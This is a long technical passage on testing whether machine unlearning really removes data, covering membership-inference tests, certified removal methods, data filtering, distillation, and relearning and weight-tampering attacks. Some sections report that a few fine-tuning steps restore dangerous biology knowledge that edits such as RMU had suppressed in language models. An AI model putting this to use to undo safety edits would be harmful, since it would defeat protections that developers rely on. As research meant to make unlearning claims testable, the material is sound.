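This bound is twice the limit for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one, because the proof compares the unlearned models from the two swapped divisions, and each may differ from the retrained model in a different direction. With δ = 0, the bound is 0.49 at ε = 0.5 and 0.92 at ε = 1. Above about ε = 1.1 it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Applying the definition twice gives a tighter limit for δ = 0, (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which is 0.76 at ε = 1.

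Tu and colleagues trained models on small colour images with differential privacy at ε = 50, 150 and 600, and without it. Scores fell as ε rose, as the theory suggests, but the bound itself can't be tested at these values. Their comparison with ordinary attacks is more useful. On a plain membership score, where higher is better, retraining got 0.488 and the model without any unlearning got 0.380. All six approximate unlearning methods scored below 0.380, including the one with the best game score by a clear margin.

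A zero advantage doesn't show that the model matches a retrained one. A method that made the classifier return random risks for everybody would also get zero advantage, because it would treat forgotten and unseen patients alike. The measured advantage also depends on which attacks are used. All the attacks Tu and colleagues used judge one record at a time, but an attacker could combine the withdrawn patient's four records, since they were either all in the training data or all out of it.

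### Language models and TOFU

The usual test for a language model comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. For each question the model was meant to forget, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, which is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a correct one, adjusted for length. A model that knows the answer might have a ratio of 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, and one that doesn't might have a ratio near 1.

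The evaluator lists these ratios for the unlearned model and for one retrained model, then compares the lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value, the test takes the share of ratios below it in each list, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. TOFU reports this p-value as the "forget quality", and researchers commonly count anything above 0.05 as a pass.

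An unlearned model passes more easily when the forget set is small. Suppose 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5, compared with 45% of the retrained model's, and this gap of 0.25 is the largest between the two distributions. With 40 questions, about two authors' worth, the gap has to exceed about 0.30 for the model to fail, so it passes. With 400 questions the limit is about 0.10, and the same model fails. A high p-value may therefore only mean that the test had too little data.

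When the test uses a single retrained model and 400 questions, a model can fail because of the modest difference that a new seed makes. The p-value is valid only if the answers are independent, and answers to 20 questions about the same author are not. Because the test pools all the ratios, a model can pass while its answers to individual questions are quite different from the retrained model's. The p-value also can't be converted into an ε.

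An evaluator with one unlearned model and 19 retrained ones can avoid the seed problem by measuring the gap between every pair of the 20 models and finding the model with the largest average gap from the others. If the unlearned model came from the same distribution as the rest, it would have the largest average gap only one time in 20. This test is feasible in TOFU, where "retraining" means repeating only the fine-tuning on the invented authors, but not for a large language model that must be retrained from scratch.

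### Queries near the forgotten record

A test covers only the queries sent. If the clinic compares risks only for the patient's exact records, it may miss how the model responds to slightly altered ones, which an outsider can also send.

Hsu and colleagues measure this as residual knowledge. They make 100 copies of a forgotten picture, each with a little random noise added, and count how many the unlearned model recognises. They then divide by the count for a retrained model. If the unlearned model recognises 60 of the copies and the retrained one 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information from the forgotten picture.

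One study tested unlearning half of one class in several image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under a perturbation of about 0.03. Continuing to train on the retain set alone left the residual-knowledge ratio almost as high as in the original model. In a smaller experiment, one method differed from retraining by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four standard measures, compared with 7.8 for the original model, but its residual-knowledge ratio stayed above 1.

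Some methods had the opposite problem and overshot. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, made it misclassify 61% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 9% for retrained models. The ratio for gradient ascent was below 1 even without noise. Hsu and colleagues consider overshooting more tolerable because the model can no longer recognise the pictures, but it is still a failure for the clinic's claim.

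Their own method, RURK, trains the model to do badly on altered copies of the forgotten pictures as well as on the pictures themselves. It kept the ratio near 1 for small perturbations and below 1 for larger ones. They set the ratio for retraining to exactly 1, which amounts to comparing a retrained model with itself, so the results don't show how much two retrained models would differ. The clinic should also calculate the ratio for pairs of retrained models and check whether any unlearned models fall outside the range of those ratios.

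The theory in the same paper is less convincing than the measurements. Hsu and colleagues argue that even models with a certified (ε,δ) guarantee must disagree near a forgotten sample. Their proposition assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. It concludes that the two models disagree on a given input, or on one very near it, with probability at least about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). This lower bound is about 3% at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01.

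The result follows mostly from the assumption. With thousands of input dimensions, a region that covers half of all inputs comes very close to nearly every point, so the assumption almost guarantees disagreement nearby. ε and δ limit how different the two distributions may be but don't require any difference. Exact retraining satisfies the definition for every ε and δ, so a formula in those two numbers can't prove that a certified method leaks. Two retrained models would also disagree on some altered pictures. A valid weight-level guarantee covers altered records too, since querying a model is post-processing, so the danger is to operators who tested only the exact records.

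### Outsiders with their own reference model

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) shows that an outsider may need only one substitute model, trained on public data, to attack a model that has unlearned a whole class.

A classifier trained without automobiles usually labels them as trucks, the most similar class in its training data. Many unlearning methods lower the "automobile" score without reproducing this behavior. The attack first finds the remaining class that retrained models most often confuse with the forgotten one. It then trains a simple program on the unlearned model's "truck" scores to tell pictures of trucks from pictures of the other remaining classes. Finally, it runs the program on pictures of automobiles and records the share labeled as trucks. The closer this share is to the retrained models' share, the better the unlearning.

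The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The first two columns are averages over forgetting each of the ten classes in turn. A retrained model scores 100 on the standard attack. In the last column, the forgotten class was "automobile", and the attacker had one reference model, trained on pictures that the operator hadn't used.

| Model | Standard attack | Share assigned to the nearest class | Same share, attacker with public data only |
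|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 95% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 97 | 85% | 67% |
| SCAR | 96 | 72% | 55% |
| SVD | 97 | 67% | 48% |
| SalUn | 96 | 10% | 2% |
| TREW | 98 | 96% | 86% |

The five unlearning methods looked nearly the same on the standard attack, and all reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. But SalUn's model assigned almost none of the forgotten pictures to the class a retrained model would choose. In the public-data test, all ten existing methods scored between 2% and 67%, compared with 83% for the reference model.

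TREW spreads the probability of the forgotten class over the remaining classes, giving more to those whose last-layer weights are most similar to the forgotten class's, and trains the model to output those probabilities. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed TREW themselves with this attack in mind, so its good result doesn't show how it would do against a different one.

A single reference model is enough to reveal a gap of 80 percentage points, but not to judge a small one. Fine-tuning's 67% might be within the range of retrained models, but one model can't show that range. The attack also needs a forgotten class with many pictures, but the clinic's case involves one patient with four records.

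### Averages that hide exposed people

Suppose 200 patients withdraw together. The guesser does no better than chance on 196 of them but is always right about the other four, who have rare diseases. Its average accuracy is 51%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.04 under the formula for error rates. The clinic could publish that number even though the four patients with rare diseases are fully exposed.

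The competition's score has the same weakness, because it averages points over the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the highest ε of any photograph instead. They decided against it because they feared it would be too pessimistic, and because many methods with different typical results looked alike in the worst case. Averaging is sensible for ranking methods, but a person who asks for deletion needs to know about her own record, and many methods that differ on average do about equally badly for the most exposed person.

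In Tu and colleagues' game, the evaluator can make more sensitive records appear more often, so that failures on them count for more. In their experiments, however, they gave every record the same weight.

Reporting the worst case requires stronger evidence for each patient, because a few of the 200 will look exposed by chance. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the clinic can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 200. With 100 models a side, a rule that never errs for a particular patient then supports an ε of only 2.4 for her, instead of 3.3. The clinic can reduce this loss by choosing a short list of people to test before it looks at any results. The best candidates are those whose records the original model had probably memorised.

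## Open weights: methods that can support a weight-level claim

The operator of a closed API decides what customers can do with the model, so it can list the possible queries and check that unlearned and retrained models answer them alike. Nobody can write such a list for a model that anyone can download. Downloaders might average the clinic's classifier with another hospital's, fine-tune it on dental records, or inspect it with tools that don't exist yet. The weight-level standard covers all these uses because they are post-processing of the published file, and post-processing can't increase ε or δ.

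No standard weaker than the weight-level one covers every use of the released weights. Suppose the clinic claims that g(U) and g(R) are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable for every procedure g. One such procedure returns the weights unchanged, so the claim requires U and R themselves to be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable, which is the weight-level standard.

The guarantee also limits how often attempts to recover forgotten records succeed. Suppose a downloader gets the withdrawn patient's records from another source and trains the model on them for 500 steps. If 5% of retrained models would predict her admissions with over 90% confidence after the same training, then at ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, at most 8.2% of unlearned models would.

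Matching outputs gives no such limit, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. But when they trained both models on Korean afterward, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

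### Differences that don't matter

One objection is that the weight-level standard can be stricter than anyone needs. Reordering the 1,000 hidden units in a network layer (the intermediate values it computes), along with their weights, changes neither the network's answers nor how it responds to ordinary further training. Suppose the clinic's unlearning software saves the units in order of size. Retrained models almost never come out sorted, so anyone can tell them from the unlearned models by their weights. No useful ε holds, although the difference may be harmless.

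The clinic can fix this by shuffling the units at random before publishing. Retraining from a random start already makes every order equally likely, so the shuffle doesn't change the distribution of retrained models. The shuffle also erases any information hidden in the order of the units. The order of 1,000 units can encode about 8,500 bits, enough for a short medical record.

Other differences are harder to dismiss because they affect fine-tuning. In the f(x) = a·b·x example, the weights (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) give the same answers but react differently to fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues call certified removal a very strong notion and say a weaker one may meet the data owner's expectations equally well. For open weights, though, justifying a weaker notion would require showing that no downloader can ever use the differences it ignores.

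### Retraining all or part of the model

Full retraining meets the weight-level standard with ε = δ = 0 for any kind of model, provided nothing in the new run depends on the forget set. Neel and colleagues point out that deleting a record may not protect future models if developers use older models as inputs to train them. The clinic would make this mistake if it started from an old checkpoint or added synthetic records generated by the old model. Its classifier is small and learns from only 12,000 records, so retraining takes little compute and the clinic has little reason to use another method. The developer of a large language model would have to repeat a much larger training run.

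Sharded training reduces the computation needed for later retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed it as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) in *Machine Unlearning*. The operator splits the data into shards, trains one model on each with no exchange of information between them, and combines the models' answers to each query, for example by majority vote. The operator also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before adding each one. When someone asks for deletion, the operator returns to the weights saved before that person's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

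Suppose the clinic makes ten shards of four slices each and keeps each patient's records in one slice. If training time grows in proportion to the data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume, the four stages for one shard take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of time, or 10 in total. Deleting a patient from the first slice means repeating all 10 units, and deleting one from the last means repeating 4. The average deletion takes 7.5 units, while retraining all ten shards takes 100. But if ten patients in randomly chosen shards withdraw together, their requests affect 6.5 shards on average and much of the saving disappears. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests among SISA's limitations.

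Researchers disagree about what SISA guarantees. Neel and colleagues call its criterion weak because it requires only that retraining could have produced the resulting model. Guo and colleagues credit it with certified removal at ε = 0. SISA does achieve this if the operator assigns patients to shards without looking at their data, retrains with fresh randomness, and receives deletion requests that don't depend on the published models. Each model then has exactly the distribution that retraining the whole sharded system would give it. A downloader who kept the previous release can still see that nine of the ten models are unchanged and look for traces of the deleted record in the tenth.

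Accuracy can drop because each model trains on less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs methods such as transfer learning on complex ones. In transfer learning, each shard's model starts from one already trained on other data, so the weight-level claim holds only if that starting model was never trained on the forget set.

### Convex models: a Newton step and noise

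Some models, such as logistic regression, have a convex training error, which is shaped like a bowl. With a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, the bowl has a single lowest point, and the operator can estimate where that point moves when a record leaves. Guo and colleagues built their removal method on this:

1. Before training, the operator draws a random vector b and adds b·w to the training error, where w is the list of weights. This random tilt will hide small mistakes later.
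2. It trains the model until the weights reach the lowest point, w*.
3. When a record has to go, it calculates Δ, the gradient of that record's share of the error at w*. It also calculates the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the error on the remaining data curves. The new weights are w* + H⁻¹Δ, which is called a Newton step.
4. It adds a limit on the remaining mistake to a running total. Once the total exceeds what b can hide, it retrains from scratch with a new b.

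A model with one weight estimates the average hospital stay of four patients, who stayed 2, 4, 6 and 20 days. Its error is half the squared difference between the weight and each stay, summed over the patients, and is lowest at w* = 8. For removing the last patient, Δ is 8 − 20 = −12, and H is 3 because each remaining patient adds 1. The new weight is 8 − 12/3 = 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6. The Newton step is always exact for squared error, so least-squares regression needs no noise and achieves ε = 0.

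In logistic regression the step is slightly off, and the direction of the error can reveal the record. If the clinic scales every record to length 1 or less, the gradient left after one removal is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records and λ is the regularisation strength. With 12,000 records and λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.0083. Removing the patient's four records one at a time gives a total limit of 0.033. Removing them together raises it to 0.133, because the limit for a batch grows with the square of its size. To hide 0.033 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each entry of b needs a standard deviation of about 0.33. With 50 features, this noise typically moves the weights by a total distance of no more than about 0.002, so it would hardly affect the predictions.

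Guo and colleagues measured how long a removal takes:

| Task | What the method covers | Time to remove | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | The whole model | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Sorting photographs by scene | The last layer, on top of a public network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Judging film reviews | The last layer, on top of a public network | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| Reading house numbers | The last layer, on top of a network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

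At ε = 1, the scene classifier could handle over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The middle two rows suggest it would be practical for a hospital to freeze a public network and train only the last layer on its patients' records. The weight-level claim then holds as long as the public network was never trained on those records.

Unusual records are harder to remove. In the handwriting experiment, oddly shaped digits needed the largest updates, so removing the record of a patient with a rare disease would use more of the noise budget than removing a typical patient's. The operator also has to add b before the first training run, so it can't apply the method to a model trained without b. The removal step adds no fresh noise, so the method doesn't protect the record from someone who has the model from both before and after the removal, as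 Neel and colleagues note.

The method only works for convex errors, and it scales badly. H has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that even when the model is convex, if it has about as many weights as records, one Newton step needs so much noise that it damages the rest of the model, while two steps need far less. For one record out of 12,000, the paper's formula implies that two steps need roughly a hundred times less noise, leaving constant factors aside.

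### Convex models: gradient descent and published noise

Neel and colleagues avoid the Hessian by running ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data and adding noise only to the published copy of the weights. Each pass over the data multiplies the distance to the error's lowest point by at most (M − m)/(M + m), where M and m are the largest and smallest curvature of the error. Deleting one of n records moves the lowest point by at most 2L/(mn), where L limits how strongly one record can pull on the weights. With n = 12,000, L = 1, m = 0.1 and M = 0.9, the lowest point moves by at most 0.0017, and each pass removes at least a fifth of the remaining distance.

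The table gives the results of their formulas for these values at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for a model whose 50 weights must stay within a region of diameter 10.

| What the next update starts from | Passes for the first deletion | Passes to train from scratch | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret copy without noise | 10 | 49 | 0.0078 |
| A secret copy without noise | 31 | 70 | 0.00006 |
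| The published, noisy model | 44 | 70 | 0.00013 |

The last two rows show what the operator saves if its stored state doesn't have to meet the standard. Starting each update from the published model instead of a secret copy takes twice as much noise and 13 more passes, which undo the noise added last time. It also rules out very short updates, because the proof requires at least 31 passes before those 13. With a secret copy, the operator can stop after 10 passes if it accepts more noise. The claim about each published model still holds because downloaders never see the secret copy.

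Publishing with fresh noise also limits what a downloader who saved the old file can learn by comparing it with the new one. Neel and colleagues note that the models before and after a deletion, taken together, satisfy differential privacy at 2ε and 2δ.

### The noise calculation

These methods work for small models partly because the noise is tiny. Large networks need far more, even when unlearning leaves the weights very close to the retrained ones. Suppose the two weight vectors are at most 0.01 apart, measured as the length of the difference between them. The usual rule for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation per weight of

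σ = 0.01 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation σ of 0.01 × 4.85/0.5, or about 0.097. The length of the whole noise vector is about σ times the square root of the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, that is 0.097 × 1,000 = 97, nearly 10,000 times the gap of 0.01 that the noise is meant to mask.

If a typical weight has a size of about 0.05, the model's weight vector has a length of about 50, and the noise vector is twice as long. The noise per weight is also almost a hundred times the 0.001 that badly damaged an image classifier in Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay's experiment. Calculating the noise exactly instead of using the usual rule lowers it to about 0.07 per weight, which doesn't help much.

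The noise only has to cover the gap between the two models, which lies along a single direction, and a standard deviation of 0.097 easily covers a gap of 0.01. But that direction depends on the deleted record, so an operator that added noise only there would reveal the record. The operator therefore has to add noise in all million directions, although most of that noise hides no difference between the models.

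An operator that still has the retain set can sometimes add less noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) proves that the noise can depend on how far one deletion could have moved a model trained on that particular dataset, rather than on the worst case over all possible datasets. For example, one extra patient hardly changes a clinic's median age if hundreds of the remaining patients are close to that age, but could change it by decades in another clinic.

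### Certificates for neural networks

Most earlier certified methods for models with non-convex training error, such as neural networks, make assumptions that large language models don't meet. All the methods compared in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) require a smooth error, most require a known limit on how sharply it curves, and some require a single best set of weights. Nobody can calculate a useful limit for a language model, and reordering its hidden units gives a huge number of equally good sets of weights. Newton-type methods also assume that training has reached a minimum, as *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes, but developers usually stop training a language model long before that.

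Qiao and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian by storing one vector for each training record, which estimates how the final weights would differ without that record. Deleting a record then only requires adding its vector to the weights, plus noise. But each vector has as many numbers as the model has weights. For the clinic, 12,000 vectors of 50,000 numbers take about 2.4 gigabytes. For a model with 7 billion weights and only a million training documents, the vectors would take about 28 petabytes.

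The method of Koloskova and colleagues needs no assumptions about the error. It caps the length of the weight vector, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, capping the length of the gradient and adding Gaussian noise to all the weights at every step. The caps keep the unlearned and retrained models from drifting far apart, and the repeated noise gradually hides the distance between them. Because each step uses only retained data, it is post-processing of the original model, and the noise strengthens the guarantee.

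Spreading the noise over many steps makes each addition smaller but doesn't reduce the total. In the simplest formula, the noise per step shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, but the total of independent additions grows at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. For the gap of 0.01, the total is about 0.2 per weight, twice as much as adding the noise all at once. The benefit is that the network can repair a little of the damage between additions.

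Fine-tuning often can't repair enough of the damage from the noise. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied this method to a small image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. The certificate still holds because the same noise also damages the retrained reference.

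They also argue that certificates of this type can't give both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining. The guarantee covers any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose a fixed number of steps from the trained model gives a poor result only 5% of the time. At ε = 0.5, the same number of steps from random weights must then give a poor result at most about 8.2% of the time. Training from random weights on the retain set is retraining, so retraining would take no more steps than unlearning, and unlearning would save nothing. The argument applies only when the guarantee holds for every starting point and the number of steps doesn't depend on the starting point. It doesn't apply to the method of Neel and colleagues, whose proof relies on the old weights already being close to the new minimum.

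Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst case with Δ(ρ), a distance that the gap between the original and retrained models exceeds with probability at most ρ. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time, so with a million weights in 100 blocks, each step changes only 10,000 of them. This prevented the collapse on two small image datasets, although the privacy losses of the blocks add up, which leaves less of the privacy budget for each. The weak point for an operator is that the certificate holds only if their experimental estimate of Δ(ρ) is right, and checking it means training models with and without the forget set.

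### Filtering the data before training

Developers of language models can also filter out data before training. The resulting model is by definition one retrained without the removed documents, so the weight-level claim holds for those documents with ε = 0 and no added noise. The claim doesn't cover the documents' topics or any copies the filter missed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out texts about dangerous biology. A keyword list cleared 91.6% of the main training documents. The stronger of two filters deleted the rest, while the weaker one used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

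The filtered models scored at about chance on questions asked without multiple-choice options, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which took 17 hours on two processors. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the post-training safeguards tested for comparison, but it didn't change what the filtered models knew about biology.

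Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. No weight-level guarantee prevents this, because a model that never trained on a paper can still read it in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one topic, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

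Filtering takes little compute only if it is done before training. If someone asks for deletion afterwards, the developer has to repeat the run on all 550 billion tokens. It also has to find the data to delete. The clinic can find a patient by her record number, but a developer using web text may miss a forum post that misspells her name.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used a standard method to suppress an unwanted ability in a model, then distilled that model into a student with random starting weights. When they tried to retrain the ability, the student learned it much more slowly than the suppressed model, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained without the data. The result depends on the teacher. In their arithmetic experiments, the best teacher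 kept 80% accuracy on the permitted problems and scored 1.3% on the forbidden ones. Another teacher scored 62% on the permitted problems and 6.8% on the forbidden ones, and its student was easier to retrain.

In theory, distillation can turn a query-level guarantee into a weight-level one, because the student's weights depend on the old model only through the answers it gave during distillation. If those answers, taken together, are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained teacher's, then by post-processing the student's weights are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable from those of a student distilled from the retrained teacher. This requires a proof that covers every answer the teacher gives, and the distillation texts can't include the forget set. The unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested have no such proof, and their distillation texts came from the full training data, including the forget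 set. Lee and colleagues can therefore claim that their students resisted the attacks they tried, but not a value of ε.

Training a student from scratch takes about as much computation as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. It multiplies each weight by 1 − α and adds random noise scaled by α·β. In their small-scale tests, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, with 60–80% of the computation, and they had to label only 0.01% of the training data. They considered filtering impractical at large scale because it requires labelling all the data, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter suggests that rough labels can be enough, although it also removed many harmless documents.

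UNDO's results were weaker on an existing language model with 2 billion weights. The model became harder to retrain on dangerous topics, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

UNDO's noise is also too small for a certificate. In the main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, which adds noise of about 0.002 per weight in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Shrinking the weights reduces a gap of 0.01 to 0.004, but hiding the remaining gap at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise of about 0.039, roughly twenty times what UNDO adds. In the test on the larger model, β was zero, so UNDO only multiplied every weight by 0.75, which anyone could reverse before distillation began. Distillation then changed the weights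 further, but Lee and colleagues do not prove how much of the old model it erased.

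## Testing released weights by inspection and fine-tuning

Few operators of large language models add the noise needed to certify unlearning. Most edit the weights with less demanding methods and can offer only evidence that the result resembles a model retrained without the data. Anyone who downloads the weights can test that resemblance by inspecting them or briefly fine-tuning the model, so operators should do both before release.

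### The relearning test

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and a retrained one briefly in the same way, then compares how much forgotten material returns. The clinic could run it like this:

1. It trains 50 classifiers on all the data and unlearns the withdrawn patient's four records from each. It trains another 50 from scratch on the retain set.
2. It fine-tunes all 100 on the retain set plus two of her four records, with the same step size and number of steps.
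3. It asks every model about her other two records, which it left out of the fine-tuning.

Suppose four of the 50 models in each group label both held-back records correctly before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 45 of the unlearned models do, but only five of the retrained ones. The clinic can be at least 95% confident that the true rate is above 78.2% for unlearned models and below 21.8% for retrained ones. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.782/0.218) = 1.28. A claim of ε = 0.5 would be false, even though the two groups had the same success rate before fine-tuning.

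The test can refute a weight-level claim because fine-tuning both groups the same way is post-processing, which can only expose differences already in the weights.

A relearning test can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one whether the unlearned model relearns more or less. *UNO* (2025) ran this test on image-generating models. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten class after fine-tuning than the retrained model did. That is a good result for someone who wants the digit gone, but it still sets the unlearned models apart from the retrained one. Each result came from a single run and 128 images, so small differences mean little.

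Even if the clinic finds no gap with this recipe, one might appear with more steps, another step size or different records.

The test needs the retrained models because a model can also learn about the held-back records from the fine-tuning itself. If 45 of the 50 unlearned models and 44 of the 50 retrained ones had labelled those records correctly, the likeliest explanation would be that both groups had learned to do so from her first two records. Without the retrained models, the clinic would have seen the success rate jump from 8% to 90% and concluded that its unlearning had failed.

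### Forgotten pictures that came back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran the test using models retrained without the forgotten data as controls. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them forget 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class. They chose unusual airplanes, which a model often fails to recognise unless it trained on them. The retrained model recognised slightly less than half of these pictures, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level.

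They then fine-tuned the models for ten passes over only the retain set, which included none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but models unlearned with three of the methods (SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling) went back to nearly 100%. Their weights must still have contained what they had learned from the forgotten pictures.

The test showed nothing for typical or randomly chosen airplanes, because the retrained model already recognised almost all of them. A relearning test at the clinic would be similarly uninformative for an ordinary patient but could reveal a lot for a patient with a rare disease.

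Recovery was a little weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never trained on. An outsider without the clinic's data may therefore recover somewhat less than the clinic does in its own test.

### What fine-tuning does to common edits

Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method for language models, can ruin the whole model because it sets no limit on how badly the model may do on the forget set. A variant called gradient difference also trains on the retain set to limit the damage.

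Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes smaller steps as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the model now gives an answer it is meant to forget, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The simplest version of NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2r/(1 + r), which is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely.

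Random misdirection for unlearning (RMU) adjusts the weights of a few layers so that text like the forget set produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer, while text like the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before. Later layers can't use the meaningless activations, but their weights don't change.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested these edits on LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using the TOFU benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer that someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. For a 20-word answer, a score of 0.071 means someone has to supply about 19 words, and a score of 0.742 means about five.

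Each attack fine-tuned the model for one pass over the retain set, the forget set or both. The table gives extraction strengths averaged over three sizes of forget set. The last column shows the model's general usefulness before the attack, from 0 to 1. Selective pruning and Chen and colleagues' own method, forget–retain pruning (FRP), both set chosen weights to zero. The two FRP rows differ in how strongly the method protects weights that matter for the retain set.

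| Method | Before fine-tuning | After retain set | After forget set | After both | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
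| FRP, no protection | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, some protection | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

RMU reduced the model's usefulness the least, and its forgetting was the easiest to undo. Gradient ascent reduced usefulness the most. Fine-tuning on the retain set then restored usefulness to 0.598, about the level of the retrained model, but also recovered some of the forgotten answers.

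In the same experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, RMU's extraction strength started at 0.054 and rose only to 0.123 after fine-tuning on the retain set and 0.139 after fine-tuning on the forget set. After fine-tuning on both, it was 0.755, compared with 0.082 for the retrained model. An operator who had tried only the first two attacks might have thought the unlearning was fairly robust. The forget-set attack may have had little effect partly because one pass over that set takes only about 50 steps.

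Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the table can't show how much retrained models differ from one another. That hardly matters for RMU's gap of 0.67, but it could matter for FRP's gap of 0.03.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that after edits like RMU, fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set, or closely related to it, restored all the forgotten knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't. Fine-tuning on material from one forgotten subject could also restore knowledge of another.

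### Tests without a retrained model

Nobody is likely to retrain a large language model from scratch just to provide a control, so most tests on such models compare the unlearned model with the original. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* for eight methods that try to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked 65 edited models with prompts and with changes to their weights or activations. The table gives results for some of the methods. Random guessing would score 0.25 on the biology questions.

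| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. A review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), reports that dozens of steps have consistently been enough to undo the best methods.

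Some of the recovery could be new learning, so these results don't strictly refute a weight-level claim. But 16 steps are unlikely to teach a model this much biology from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had never trained on the filtered texts, resisted thousands of steps, although the comparison is imperfect because the models and the attack were different.

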